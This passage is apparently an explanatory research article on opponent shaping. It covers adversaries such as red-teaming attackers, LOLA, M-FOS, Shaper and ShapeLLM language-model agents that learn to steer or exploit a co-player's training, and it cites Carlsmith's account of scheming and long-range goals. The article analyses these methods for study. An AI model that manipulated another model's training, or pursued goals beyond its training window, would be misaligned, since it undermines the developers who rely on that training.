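# When training rewards an AI adversary for steering how its target learns

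## What it means for an adversary to be rewarded for its target's later learning

In adversarial training, developers improve one model by pitting another against it. In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot, and developers train the chatbot to refuse those prompts. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, which may be a model that is still learning. The adversary is the model that earns reward when another model fails or loses, and the target is the model whose weights or behaviour change in response.

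The adversary and its target usually both keep learning for the whole run, so the adversary can earn a high score in more than one way. It can find attacks that work on the target as it is now, or it can behave in a way that teaches the target the wrong lesson and exploit that mistake in a later round. Researchers who study learning agents in games call the second approach shaping, and several groups have built agents that do it by design. People who build red-teaming systems mostly do not intend it, but their training setups could still reward it. Whether they do depends on which data the target trains on, how far into the future the adversary's reward extends, and what the developers restore between rounds.

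### The common loop

An episode is one attempt or one game, with a reward at the end. The adversary acts and the target responds. A judge (such as a program, a grading model or a person) scores the exchange, and an optimiser then adjusts both models to make whatever scored well more likely. The next episode starts with a slightly different adversary and target.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a simple example, Self-RedTeam. Its attacker rewrites seed prompts into disguised harmful requests, its defender answers them, and a safety reward model grades the result for both. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a red-teaming model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its own systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), that attacker earns reward for successful exploits, while the defenders earn reward for resisting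 attacks and completing their tasks. The two rewards need not be exact opposites, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that in safety work they cannot be, because attacker and defender have distinct objectives.

Many developers alternate between training the attacker and training the defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), training switches between the two models every N steps, and the weights of the model not being trained stay frozen. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), each round has two training jobs for the attacker and then one for the defender. In each attacker job, the attacker writes 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful behaviours and receives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each successful attack is then used to train the defender, through a pair that ranks a short refusal above the harmful answer the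 defender gave. The attacker's output therefore determines what the defender is trained on, even though the attacker's reward doesn't depend on how the defender will behave in the next round.

### What the gradient pays for

Write φ for the adversary's parameters and θ for the target's, and let R(φ, θ) be the adversary's expected reward in one episode. Ordinary training moves φ in the direction

∇φ R(φ, θ), while θ stays fixed.

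This rewards attacks that work on the target as it currently is. The target changes between updates and the adversary adapts, but the adversary gets no credit in the calculation for causing those changes. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as treating the other agents as "a fixed background". An agent that learns this way is usually called a naive learner.

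Now suppose the adversary's objective covers two episodes with a target update in between. The target begins at θ₀ and moves to θ₁, and θ₁ depends on φ because the target trained on what the adversary did. The objective is R(φ, θ₀) + R(φ, θ₁), and its gradient is

∂R(φ, θ₀)/∂φ + ∂R(φ, θ₁)/∂φ + (∂θ₁/∂φ)ᵀ · ∂R(φ, θ₁)/∂θ₁.

The first two pieces are the ordinary gradient, added up over two episodes. The last piece runs through the target's update. It is the product of how much a change in the adversary's behaviour alters what the target becomes and how much that alteration is worth to the adversary in the next episode. So it rewards making the target easier to beat, and it can favour an action that loses reward in the current episode. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, prove the general version, calling the ordinary gradient the direct term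 and the last piece the shaping term. Their theorem covers any opponent whose internal state changes by a differentiable rule, whether that state is a set of weights or beliefs. LOLA, the algorithm that began this line of work, covers the case of weights.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extends the sum to a longer chain of updates, which adds a term for the effect of the agent's current policy on its own future weights. The paper separates this own-learning term from the peer-learning term, which rewards shaping. It also shows that looking ahead without the peer-learning term can fail. In its example, two players each control a single number. The first player earns the product of the two numbers and the second earns its negative, so the game is purely adversarial. An agent trained to do well after one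 round of updates, but on the assumption that it had no effect on its opponent's learning, got worse as training went on. When the peer-learning term was included, the agent converged to a winning strategy.

Shcherbinin and colleagues tested the terms separately in Stag Hunt, a coordination game in which two players do best by cooperating but can settle on a safer, worse outcome. Ordinary gradients led to cooperation from 27.0 percent of the starting points on a grid, and the full update raised that to 42.6 percent. The gain came from the peer-learning term, which accounts for a player's influence on others. They explain that the own-learning term is zero at an equilibrium while the peer-learning term generally is not, so only the peer-learning term continues to change the players' strategies there. The game is very small, though, and their experiments with neural networks gave noisier results.

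The shaping term can operate even if nobody writes it down explicitly. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) derives it by applying the standard policy gradient to a longer return. A naive agent gets credit for an action only from rewards later in the same episode, while the paper's agent also gets credit from rewards in the episodes that follow, after its co-players have updated. The method doesn't take derivatives through anyone's learning or need access to the co-players' weights. A red-teaming developer could therefore introduce the incentive unintentionally by adding up the attacker's reward over a period that includes defender updates.

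### Five conditions

An adversary has influence when the target trains on what the adversary produces. A target can also learn without this influence. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Al-Shedivat and colleagues in which the agent met an opponent trained in advance by self-play, then met the same opponent after one more step of that training. The opponent improved between meetings, but the agent's behaviour did not affect how it changed, so ∂θ₁/∂φ was zero and the shaping term vanished. Co-trained red-teaming nearly always gives the adversary influence, because its purpose is to train the defender on the attacks.

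Span means that the period over which the adversary collects reward includes at least one target update. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) deliberately uses a schedule that meets this condition. Each trial lasts 1,000 episodes. The ordinary players update after every episode, while the shaping agent updates once per trial, on the reward summed across all the episodes. The red-teaming schedule with two attacker jobs per round does not meet the condition. The judge scores each attack immediately, against a defender that stays frozen until both jobs are over, so no attack's reward includes anything that happens after the defender has learned from it.

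In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, the unit a developer happens to call an episode, from the incentivized episode, the period over which the gradients actively pressure the model to optimise. The two often coincide because people tend to end an episode where reward arrives or the environment resets, but they can differ, and checking requires a close look at how the gradients flow. For an adversary, the practical test is whether anything that happens after the target's update can change the adversary's own update.

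Observability means that the adversary can tell how the target has changed. Some shaping algorithms assume access to the target's weights, but much less can be enough. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an update rule trained to maximise an agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches. In use, the rule's only inputs are the opponent's observed moves and the agent's own rewards and payoff table, not the opponent's policy or parameters. The agent still behaved in a way consistent with shaping and placed first on average score in a tournament against established shaping methods. However, the outer training process used exact values computed from both players' policies, so training relied on information that the agent lacked afterwards. A red-teaming attacker that begins each prompt with an empty context has far less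 information, because it has no history to draw on and anything it has learned about the defender's drift is stored in its own weights.

Speed means that the target changes enough within the reward window to affect the adversary's reward. Meulemans and colleagues point out that when a learner averages its update over a batch of B games, a single action shifts the update by only about 1/B. A policy that acts the same way in all B games can still shift it a good deal. The difficulty is assigning credit to the individual actions, which their algorithm does by summing the small effects across the batch. A plain policy gradient that ignored the parallel games gave too much weight to the current episode and lost the shaping signal. Training may therefore fail to find a shaping strategy even when one exists and the reward window is long.

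Step counts and learning rates alone are little guide to how fast a model learns. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports a co-training run with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, in which the attacker's peak learning rate was ten times the defender's. But the two models used different training algorithms, which makes these figures hard to compare. The relevant measure would be how much one defender update changes the success rate of each kind of attack.

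Outer selection means that another process picks adversaries by their results over many episodes. It can create a long horizon even when ordinary training has none. In Carlsmith's toy example, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one would have an edge, even if each agent's learning rule only optimized for a single game at a time. Krueger found this kind of effect in experiments with population-based training, where software repeatedly replaces weaker learners with copies of stronger ones. Trying several training recipes and keeping the best is also, loosely, outer selection. Carlsmith expects that pressure to be much weaker than gradient descent, which seems right for a handful of recipes but less obviously so for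 an automated search over thousands.

### A defender and two attacks

In a small example of these conditions, a defender divides its effort between defending against two attacks, with share θ on attack A and the rest on attack B. It starts at θ = 0.5. Attack A succeeds with probability 1 − θ and attack B with probability 0.6θ, so B is the weaker attack and succeeds only 60 percent of the time even when the defender ignores it. After each episode, θ rises by δ = 0.4 if the attacker used A and falls by δ if it used B. The attacker plays two episodes.

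| Order of attacks | Reward in episode 1 | θ after the update | Reward in episode 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| A, then B | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| B, then A | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| B, then B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

An attacker that maximises each episode separately opens with A, which yields 0.50, while B yields 0.30. The defender shifts towards A, so the attacker switches to B and gets 0.54, for a total of 1.04. An attacker that maximises the two-episode sum opens with B. It gets 0.20 less in the first episode but draws the defender's effort to B, then succeeds with A nine times in ten, for a total of 1.20. In the gradient, the direct term for opening with B is the loss of 0.20, and the shaping term is the gain of 0.36 in the second episode, from 0.54 to 0.90.

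Whether the feint is the attacker's best option depends on how fast the defender moves, which δ measures. Playing B and then A earns 0.8 + δ. An attacker that opens with A earns 1 − δ by repeating it or 0.8 + 0.6δ by switching to B. The feint always earns more than switching, but it earns more than repeating A only if δ exceeds 0.1. Below that, the defender moves too little for the attacker to recover the reward it gave up by opening with B.

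Span is also a matter of degree. Suppose the attacker's objective multiplies second-episode reward by a discount γ. The feint is worthwhile if 0.36γ is more than 0.20, so γ must be above about 0.56. Under a purely myopic objective, γ is zero and the attacker opens with A.

Restoring θ to 0.5 between the episodes stops the attacker's first choice from affecting the second episode. Choosing A both times now earns 0.50 per episode, for a total of 1.0, while choosing B and then A earns only 0.8. The attacker therefore gains nothing by feinting, however far ahead it plans.

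An attacker that cannot tell the first episode from the second and cannot see θ has to play A with the same probability p in both. Its expected total is 0.36 + 1.52p − 1.28p², which peaks at about 0.81 when p is near 0.59, well short of 1.20. This attacker still has a small incentive to account for its effect on the defender, because if it followed only the direct term, it would drift up to playing A about 81 percent of the time and earn 0.75. Hiding θ alone would not be enough to limit the attacker this way, because this defender moves so predictably that an attacker with only an episode counter could play B, then A, and earn the full 1.20.

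Outer selection can produce the feint even if no attacker is far-sighted. Suppose a developer trains many attackers on single-episode reward, ranks them by their total reward over two episodes, and copies the top scorers. Any attacker that happens to open with B outscores the rest by 0.16, or by 0.36 if the ranking counts only the last episode.

The example also assumes that the defender reacts to every attack, whether or not it worked, which may not be true of real systems. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the defender learns about attacks only from the successful ones. Under that rule, the example's conclusion reverses. B succeeds only 30 percent of the time at the start, so the defender learns nothing from 70 percent of the feints. Opening with B now earns 0.92 on average and opening with A earns 1.02, and A stays ahead at every possible step size. A feint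 has to succeed before it can teach the defender the wrong thing, and an attack weak enough to be expendable as a distraction often fails. This result comes from these particular numbers and may not hold in general, but it shows that the adversary's influence depends on how its output reaches the target's training data, as well as whether it does.

### Present, revealed and pursued

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can raise their scores by changing the data they will meet later. They distinguished between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued, and this distinction applies directly to adversaries. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the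 behaviour at better than chance rates; otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner performs the behaviour. Their example is a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. If some users are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive away the difficult ones is present. A short-sighted learning algorithm can hide this incentive, and an outer loop that registers the effect on the user base can reveal it.

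In the original two-attack game, where the defender reacts to every attack, the attacker has an incentive to open with B because doing so raises the total number of successes. An attacker trained on single-episode reward would not learn this feint however long it trained, so the incentive is hidden from it. Ranking attackers by their two-episode totals reveals the incentive. A given attacker may still not pursue it, because the training may be too short or the pattern too hard to find.

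Restoring θ makes the incentive absent, while a short-sighted objective only hides it. Hiding it is weaker protection, because a later and apparently harmless change to the training procedure can reveal it. If nobody sees any shaping in a red-teaming run, the incentive may be absent, hidden, or revealed to an attacker too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues built extremely simple test environments for this reason. In a game that easy, a learner should act on a revealed incentive, so a failure to act is evidence that the incentive is not revealed.

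Training can also reward an attacker for shaping its defender without the attacker learning to want to shape it. An attacker that plays B and then A may have learned only the habit of using B early and A late, with no representation of the defender's learning and no aim beyond the next success. An attacker could also come to want to shape its defender without being rewarded for it. Carlsmith notes that a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could in principle come to want gold coins for all time, since that goal may score equally well inside the ten minutes. An attacker with a similarly long-range goal might start to shape its defender even though training had never rewarded it for doing so.

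## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: agents built to shape a learning opponent

Much of the research on shaping began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The game is only partly adversarial, since both players can do well by cooperating. It is also small enough that researchers can calculate exactly how a shaping agent changes what its opponent learns, and what the agent has to know to do so.

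### Why naive learners defect

Each cell of the table gives the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the opponent does, the agent gets one point more by defecting. Two players who meet once will therefore both defect and get −2 each, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. In the iterated version, they play many rounds and can respond to earlier moves. The best-known responsive strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates gets −1 in every round, while one who always defects gets 0 once and −2 from then on. Cooperating with tit-for-tat is therefore better in a long game, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who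 cooperates with a constant defector gets −3 instead of −2.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave each player five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After training, two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round across 50 runs, which is almost complete mutual defection. Early in training, each player's random policy rewards cooperation little, so the other raises its score by defecting more, which removes any reason the first had to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same drift towards greedy play among language models.

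### LOLA: differentiating through the opponent's next step

Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, LOLA, replaces the fixed opponent of naive learning with one that is about to learn. As before, φ stands for the agent's parameters and θ for the opponent's, and R₁ and R₂ are their expected rewards. A naive opponent will next take a gradient step of size η:

Δθ = η ∇θ R₂(φ, θ).

The LOLA agent evaluates its own reward after that step, which is R₁(φ, θ + Δθ). If the step is small, this is approximately

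R₁(φ, θ) + (Δθ)ᵀ ∇θ R₁(φ, θ).

Because the opponent's gradient depends on how the agent plays, Δθ depends on φ. Differentiating through it gives the direction in which the agent moves φ:

∇φ R₁ + η (∇φ∇θ R₂)ᵀ ∇θ R₁.

The first term is the naive gradient. The second is the shaping term, in which the matrix ∇φ∇θR₂ gives how each of the agent's parameters changes each component of the opponent's gradient. Foerster and colleagues omit a third term, which comes from the effect of φ on ∇θR₁, to concentrate on the opponent's learning. Zhang and Lesser had earlier also predicted the opponent's next step, but they treated that step as fixed and looked for the best reply.

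A simplified version of the game shows why the second derivative matters so much. If neither player remembers anything, and the agent cooperates with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the payoffs are R₁ = −2 − p + 2q and R₂ = −2 − q + 2p. Changing p changes the opponent's payoff but not its gradient in q, which is always −1. The opponent therefore learns to defect whatever the agent does, and the shaping term is zero.

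Now suppose the agent cooperates with probability a after the opponent cooperates and b after the opponent defects. Over a long game, p becomes b + (a − b)q, and the opponent's gradient becomes −1 + 2(a − b). The opponent therefore learns to cooperate if a exceeds b by more than a half. When a, b and q all start at 0.5, the naive gradient is −0.5 for both a and b, so a naive agent learns to cooperate less after either move. LOLA adds 4η to the gradient for a and subtracts 4η from the gradient for b. With η = 0.25, the agent raises a and lowers b, which is a step towards tit-for-tat. If η is below 0.125, the added term is too small and a falls as well. The speed condition appears in this update, since an agent that expects its opponent to learn slowly has little reason to reward it for cooperating.

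In the full game, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 percent, against about 21 percent for naive pairs. When a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, it got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54, so shaping left both better off than mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues also tried matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Naive learners kept adjusting to each other without settling, while LOLA pairs settled on playing heads half the time, which is the only equilibrium. They suggest this may be because a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting an imbalance now would leave it open to the opponent's next update. They note a similar stabilising effect in work by Metz and colleagues on generative adversarial networks.

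A LOLA agent needs its opponent's parameters, reward function, learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement by having the agent estimate the parameters from the opponent's moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, where two players on a grid earn a point for every coin they pick up but lose two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. LOLA agents with direct access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time. With estimated parameters the figure fell to about 60 percent, while naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately. Many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't recover the actual weights, and errors in the estimate add noise to the shaping term.

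LOLA also makes assumptions about the opponent's learning rule and step size. *COLA* (2022) notes that LOLA's look-ahead rate may differ from the opponent's actual learning rate, and that LOLA is inconsistent against any opponent that is not a naive learner. When two LOLA agents play each other, each tries to shape the other without accounting for being shaped itself, which can lead to heavy losses. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in the Chicken Game, where two drivers head for each other and both lose 100 points if neither swerves.

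### M-FOS: the opponent's training run as one long game

LOLA accounts for only the opponent's next update. Lu and colleagues removed that limit with M-FOS, which treats the opponent's whole training run as a larger game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for one episode, and the state is both players' latest policies. After each episode the opponent updates, which changes the state, and the agent chooses its next policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a trial lasts 100 episodes. As in Souly and colleagues' schedule, the shaping agent's weights change only at the end of the trial, using the total reward. The next trial starts with a new, randomly initialised opponent.

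M-FOS does not have to differentiate through the opponent's update or know its learning rule, because it treats the opponent's learning as part of how the environment changes. It still has to observe the opponent, and in the prisoner's dilemma it receives the opponent's policy as an input.

Lu and colleagues paired several agents with a naive learner and reported these average rewards per round.

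| Agent | Agent's reward | Naive opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

M-FOS scored above −1, the reward for mutual cooperation, while its opponent scored below −2, the reward for mutual defection. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA falls short because it is a one-step learner, even though it has a perfect model of its opponent. But the table suggests that a long horizon is not enough by itself. Their baseline M-MAML also optimises reward over 100 opponent updates, yet it scored about the same as LOLA. M-MAML can choose only its starting policy and then has to follow ordinary gradient steps, whereas M-FOS could choose a new policy after every episode and so respond to what the opponent had just learned. Unlike LOLA, M-FOS had also trained against many earlier naive learners.

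The choice of optimiser made a large difference. The −0.51 comes from training M-FOS with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-scoring sets of weights, reached about −0.75. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm did better. The incentive to exploit LOLA was the same with both methods, but only the genetic algorithm found a way to do it, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. PPO reached near-equal scores of −1.03 and −1.02.

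The zero-sum results are closer to red-teaming. In matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 per round against a naive learner, while LOLA won 0.02. LOLA moved towards the safe equilibrium, whereas M-FOS kept the naive learner's policy moving in a cycle and anticipated each change.

M-FOS can also work from behaviour alone. In the Coin Game, it received only the record of the previous episode, not its opponent's parameters. It scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other averaged 4.25. The PPO learner facing M-FOS gradually picked up more coins of its own colour, leaving the rest to M-FOS.

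### Why a naive learner gives in to extortion

In 2012, Press and Dyson showed that a player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, using a rule that depends only on the previous round. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes the extortionate version, in which the player's payoff rises by χ for every unit increase in the co-player's, where χ is at least 1. Tit-for-tat is the case χ = 1, where both gain equally.

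In the simplified game from earlier, one extortionate strategy is for the agent to cooperate 60 percent of the time after the opponent cooperates (a = 0.6) and never after it defects (b = 0). The opponent's reward is then −2 + 0.2q and the agent's is −2 + 1.4q. The opponent's gradient in q is always positive, so a naive learner raises q until it cooperates in every round. The learner ends with −1.8 and the agent with −0.6, so the agent gains seven points for every point the learner gains.

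Given the agent's rule, each of these steps raises the learner's payoff. If the learner went back to defecting, it would lose 0.2 per round and the agent would lose 1.4. A player who understood that the agent could also change its rule might refuse to cooperate until it offered better terms, and Lu and colleagues note that an opponent could in principle overcome extortion this way. But a naive learner treats the rule as fixed, so its gradient contains no term for the pressure that refusing would put on the agent.

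People can also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which human subjects played against programs. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. The extortionate strategy outperformed a generous one when the experiment was long enough and the subjects knew that their opponent was a computer.

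Extortion alone can't explain the naive learner's −2.14 against M-FOS, because a player facing any fixed strategy can secure at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS pushed the learner's score lower by exploiting its delay in adapting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. Each time M-FOS switched to defection, the learner needed several updates to adjust and lost points in the meantime. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by training M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next policy and calculate a best response. M-FOS then settled on something close to textbook extortion and earned −0.71. Shaping only works on a target that learns, but a target that adapts completely after each change is less exploitable than one that lags behind.

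### Shaper: what the agent has to remember

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of memory. History covers the current episode so far, and an agent needs it to reward or punish recent moves. Context covers earlier episodes in the same trial and shows how the opponent has been changing. M-FOS uses two networks to hold them. Khan and colleagues' agent, Shaper, uses one recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Shaper keeps that state between episodes and clears it only at the end of the trial.

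Against naive learners in a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, Shaper averaged −0.1 per round and its opponents −2.8. The opponents cooperated almost all the time while Shaper defected. An earlier shaping agent called the Good Shepherd, which sees only the previous round, averaged −1.0 and its opponents −1.3. In matching pennies, Shaper averaged 0.9 and the Good Shepherd 0.0. A shaping agent's weights stay fixed during a trial, so without memory its behaviour is fixed too, and the opponent can learn a safe reply to it.

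Khan and colleagues then tested the two kinds of memory separately. In the first test, the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes, without any signal to the agent. The best course was then to stop shaping and exploit the opponent's fixed policy. Shaper earned −0.8 per round and the opponent earned −2.0. Without context, the agent earned −1.25 and the opponent −1.75, because the agent kept trying to shape an opponent that could no longer change.

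The second test used matching pennies. Khan and colleagues cleared Shaper's memory after every episode, so it kept history but lost context. (Their results table labels this agent as lacking history, but the text and training curves show that it lacked context.) In two-round episodes, full Shaper earned 0.5 per round and the restricted version earned 0.0. In 100-round episodes, both earned 0.5, because the restricted version had enough time to work out the opponent's current policy from its moves and then shape it as well as full Shaper did.

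In the second result, clearing the adversary's memory between episodes stopped it from shaping its opponent in short episodes but not in long ones, because the opponent's weights still carried forward what it had learned. The adversary had also still been trained on reward summed over whole trials. A red-teaming attacker that sends a single prompt resembles the two-round case, while one that can probe a defender through a long conversation is closer to the 100-round case.

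The state of the environment can also stand in for memory. Khan and colleagues found that the memoryless Good Shepherd did about as well as Shaper in the Coin Game because the grid reveals past moves. When both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has nearly always just taken the other's coin. They also found that a skilled agent could collect every coin before a beginner reached any, which left the beginner with almost no reward to learn from. An adversary can therefore benefit from preventing its target from learning, as well as from teaching it the wrong thing.

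Shaping does not always harm the target. Khan and colleagues also built a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they interact. Shaper picked up most of the defect tokens early in a trial, leaving its opponent to learn with the cooperate tokens. Shaper scored about 22.4 points per episode and its opponent 21.5, while two naive learners scored 5.6 each. The training method also mattered here. M-FOS scored 15.5 when trained with an evolutionary method but only 7.4 with reinforcement learning.

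### FURTHER and Advantage Alignment

A trial of 100 episodes still has an end, whereas the FURTHER agent in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) maximises its average reward per step as time goes to infinity. A discounted objective with factor γ has an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. With a long-run average, any finite loss at the start does not affect the objective, which depends only on the behaviour the opponent finally settles into.

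They illustrated this with Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. The opponent was a simple value-based learner that started out favouring Stravinsky. FURTHER kept choosing Bach, earning nothing, until the opponent's estimated value of Stravinsky fell below that of Bach. From then on FURTHER earned its preferred payoff of 2. LILI, a comparison method that also modelled the opponent's learning but used discounted reward, often settled for Stravinsky. Raising the discount factor γ towards 1 made LILI's training unstable.

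FURTHER uses observed actions to infer its opponents' policies and how those policies change, so it does not need their parameters. In a simulated wrestling game between two robots, where each had only a partial view of the other, it won 60.6 percent of its matches against LILI. The main paper does not test it on the prisoner's dilemma. Also, an adversary in a real training run has only a limited number of rounds to recover an early loss.

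Advantage Alignment takes almost the opposite approach and avoids simulating the opponent's updates at all. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that each opponent is learning to maximise its own return and that it chooses actions more often the more return it expects from them. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces this at time t with

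A₁(t) + βγ · (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)) · A₂(t).

The sum runs over the agent's earlier advantages in the episode, A₂ is the opponent's current advantage, and β measures how strongly the opponent responds to expected return. The extra term favours actions that help the opponent if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the opponent if it has gone badly. This resembles tit-for-tat, which is roughly what the trained agents played in the prisoner's dilemma.

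The formula contains no second derivatives, so it needs little enough computation to be used in larger games. Duque and colleagues used it in a seven-player game about harvesting apples without wiping out the bushes, where it beat every baseline they tried. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how the policies are parameterised, LOLA's shaping term has a similar form, built from products of the two players' advantages.

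Advantage Alignment still needs the opponent's rewards during training, because the agent uses them to estimate the opponent's advantage, A₂. In a negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both players' private valuations public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

### What the designers supplied

In all five methods, the opponent trains on its games against the shaping agent, so influence is built into the setup. The designers provided span, observability and speed in different ways.

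| Method | Span | Observability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | One opponent update, written into the objective | Opponent's parameters and rewards, or parameters estimated from its moves | An assumed step size, η |
| M-FOS | Reward summed over a trial | Opponent's policy in small games, its past moves in the Coin Game | Opponent updates after every episode |
| Shaper | Reward summed over a trial | Memory of moves within and across episodes | Opponent updates after every episode |
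| FURTHER | Average reward with no end point | Opponent's policy and learning, inferred from its actions | Opponent keeps updating as play goes on |
| Advantage Alignment | An extra term in the one-episode update | Opponent's rewards, used to estimate its advantages | An assumed responsiveness, β |

Only some of these methods use outer selection. Shaper's evolutionary training and the genetic version of M-FOS score whole sets of weights by their total reward over a trial and favour those that do best. LOLA and Advantage Alignment do not use outer selection.

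Foerster and colleagues' original comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of span. Their naive learners computed exact gradients from the actual parameters of an opponent that learned just as fast and trained on the same games, but they still ended in mutual defection. The LOLA agents differed only in an added term for the opponent's next update, which also let them use the opponent's reward function, and they learned to cooperate.

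## Language models that shape a co-player which is still learning

M-FOS and Shaper were small networks trained from scratch, with parts built to track an opponent across many episodes. Language models lack those parts, but their prompts can include a record of past play. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used such a record to train one language model to steer another that was still learning. They call the method ShapeLLM and describe their work as the first study of shaping between language-model agents.

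### Two copies of one small model

Both players start as copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open model from Google with roughly two billion parameters. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights. In each round, both models read a prompt with the payoffs of a two-player game and the moves from the previous round. Each then replies with a single token, such as C or D. A model that produces any other token gets a penalty one point below the lowest payoff in the game.

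A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds each, and five such games run in parallel. After each episode, the opponent updates on its last 100 moves to increase its reward per episode. The shaper updates once, at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes. That total is undiscounted, so a point won in the last round, after the opponent has updated four times, counts as much as a point won in the first.

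The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of how often each pair of moves has occurred since the trial began, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". Segura and colleagues chose counts because a full record would make the prompt longer every round. From the counts, the shaper can tell roughly how the opponent's behaviour is changing, but it has no access to the opponent's weights or learning rule.

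M-FOS faced a new opponent in each trial. Segura and colleagues say they initialise the players only once, at the start of training, so the shaper and its opponent develop together over 200 to 300 epochs. In this respect, ShapeLLM is closer to co-trained red-teaming, where the attacker faces successive versions of one defender.

### What the opponents learned to do

For comparison, Segura and colleagues trained naive learners in pairs, with both learners updating after every episode. Each trained pair then played 100 games. These are the average rewards per round.

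| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A score of 3.96 means that the shaper defected in almost every round while its opponent cooperated. As with M-FOS, extortion alone can't explain the score. An opponent can guarantee itself 1 point per round by always defecting, and if it gets at least that much, the shaper can average at most about 3.67. ShapeLLM's opponent ended up with a policy that scored far less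 than constant defection would have.

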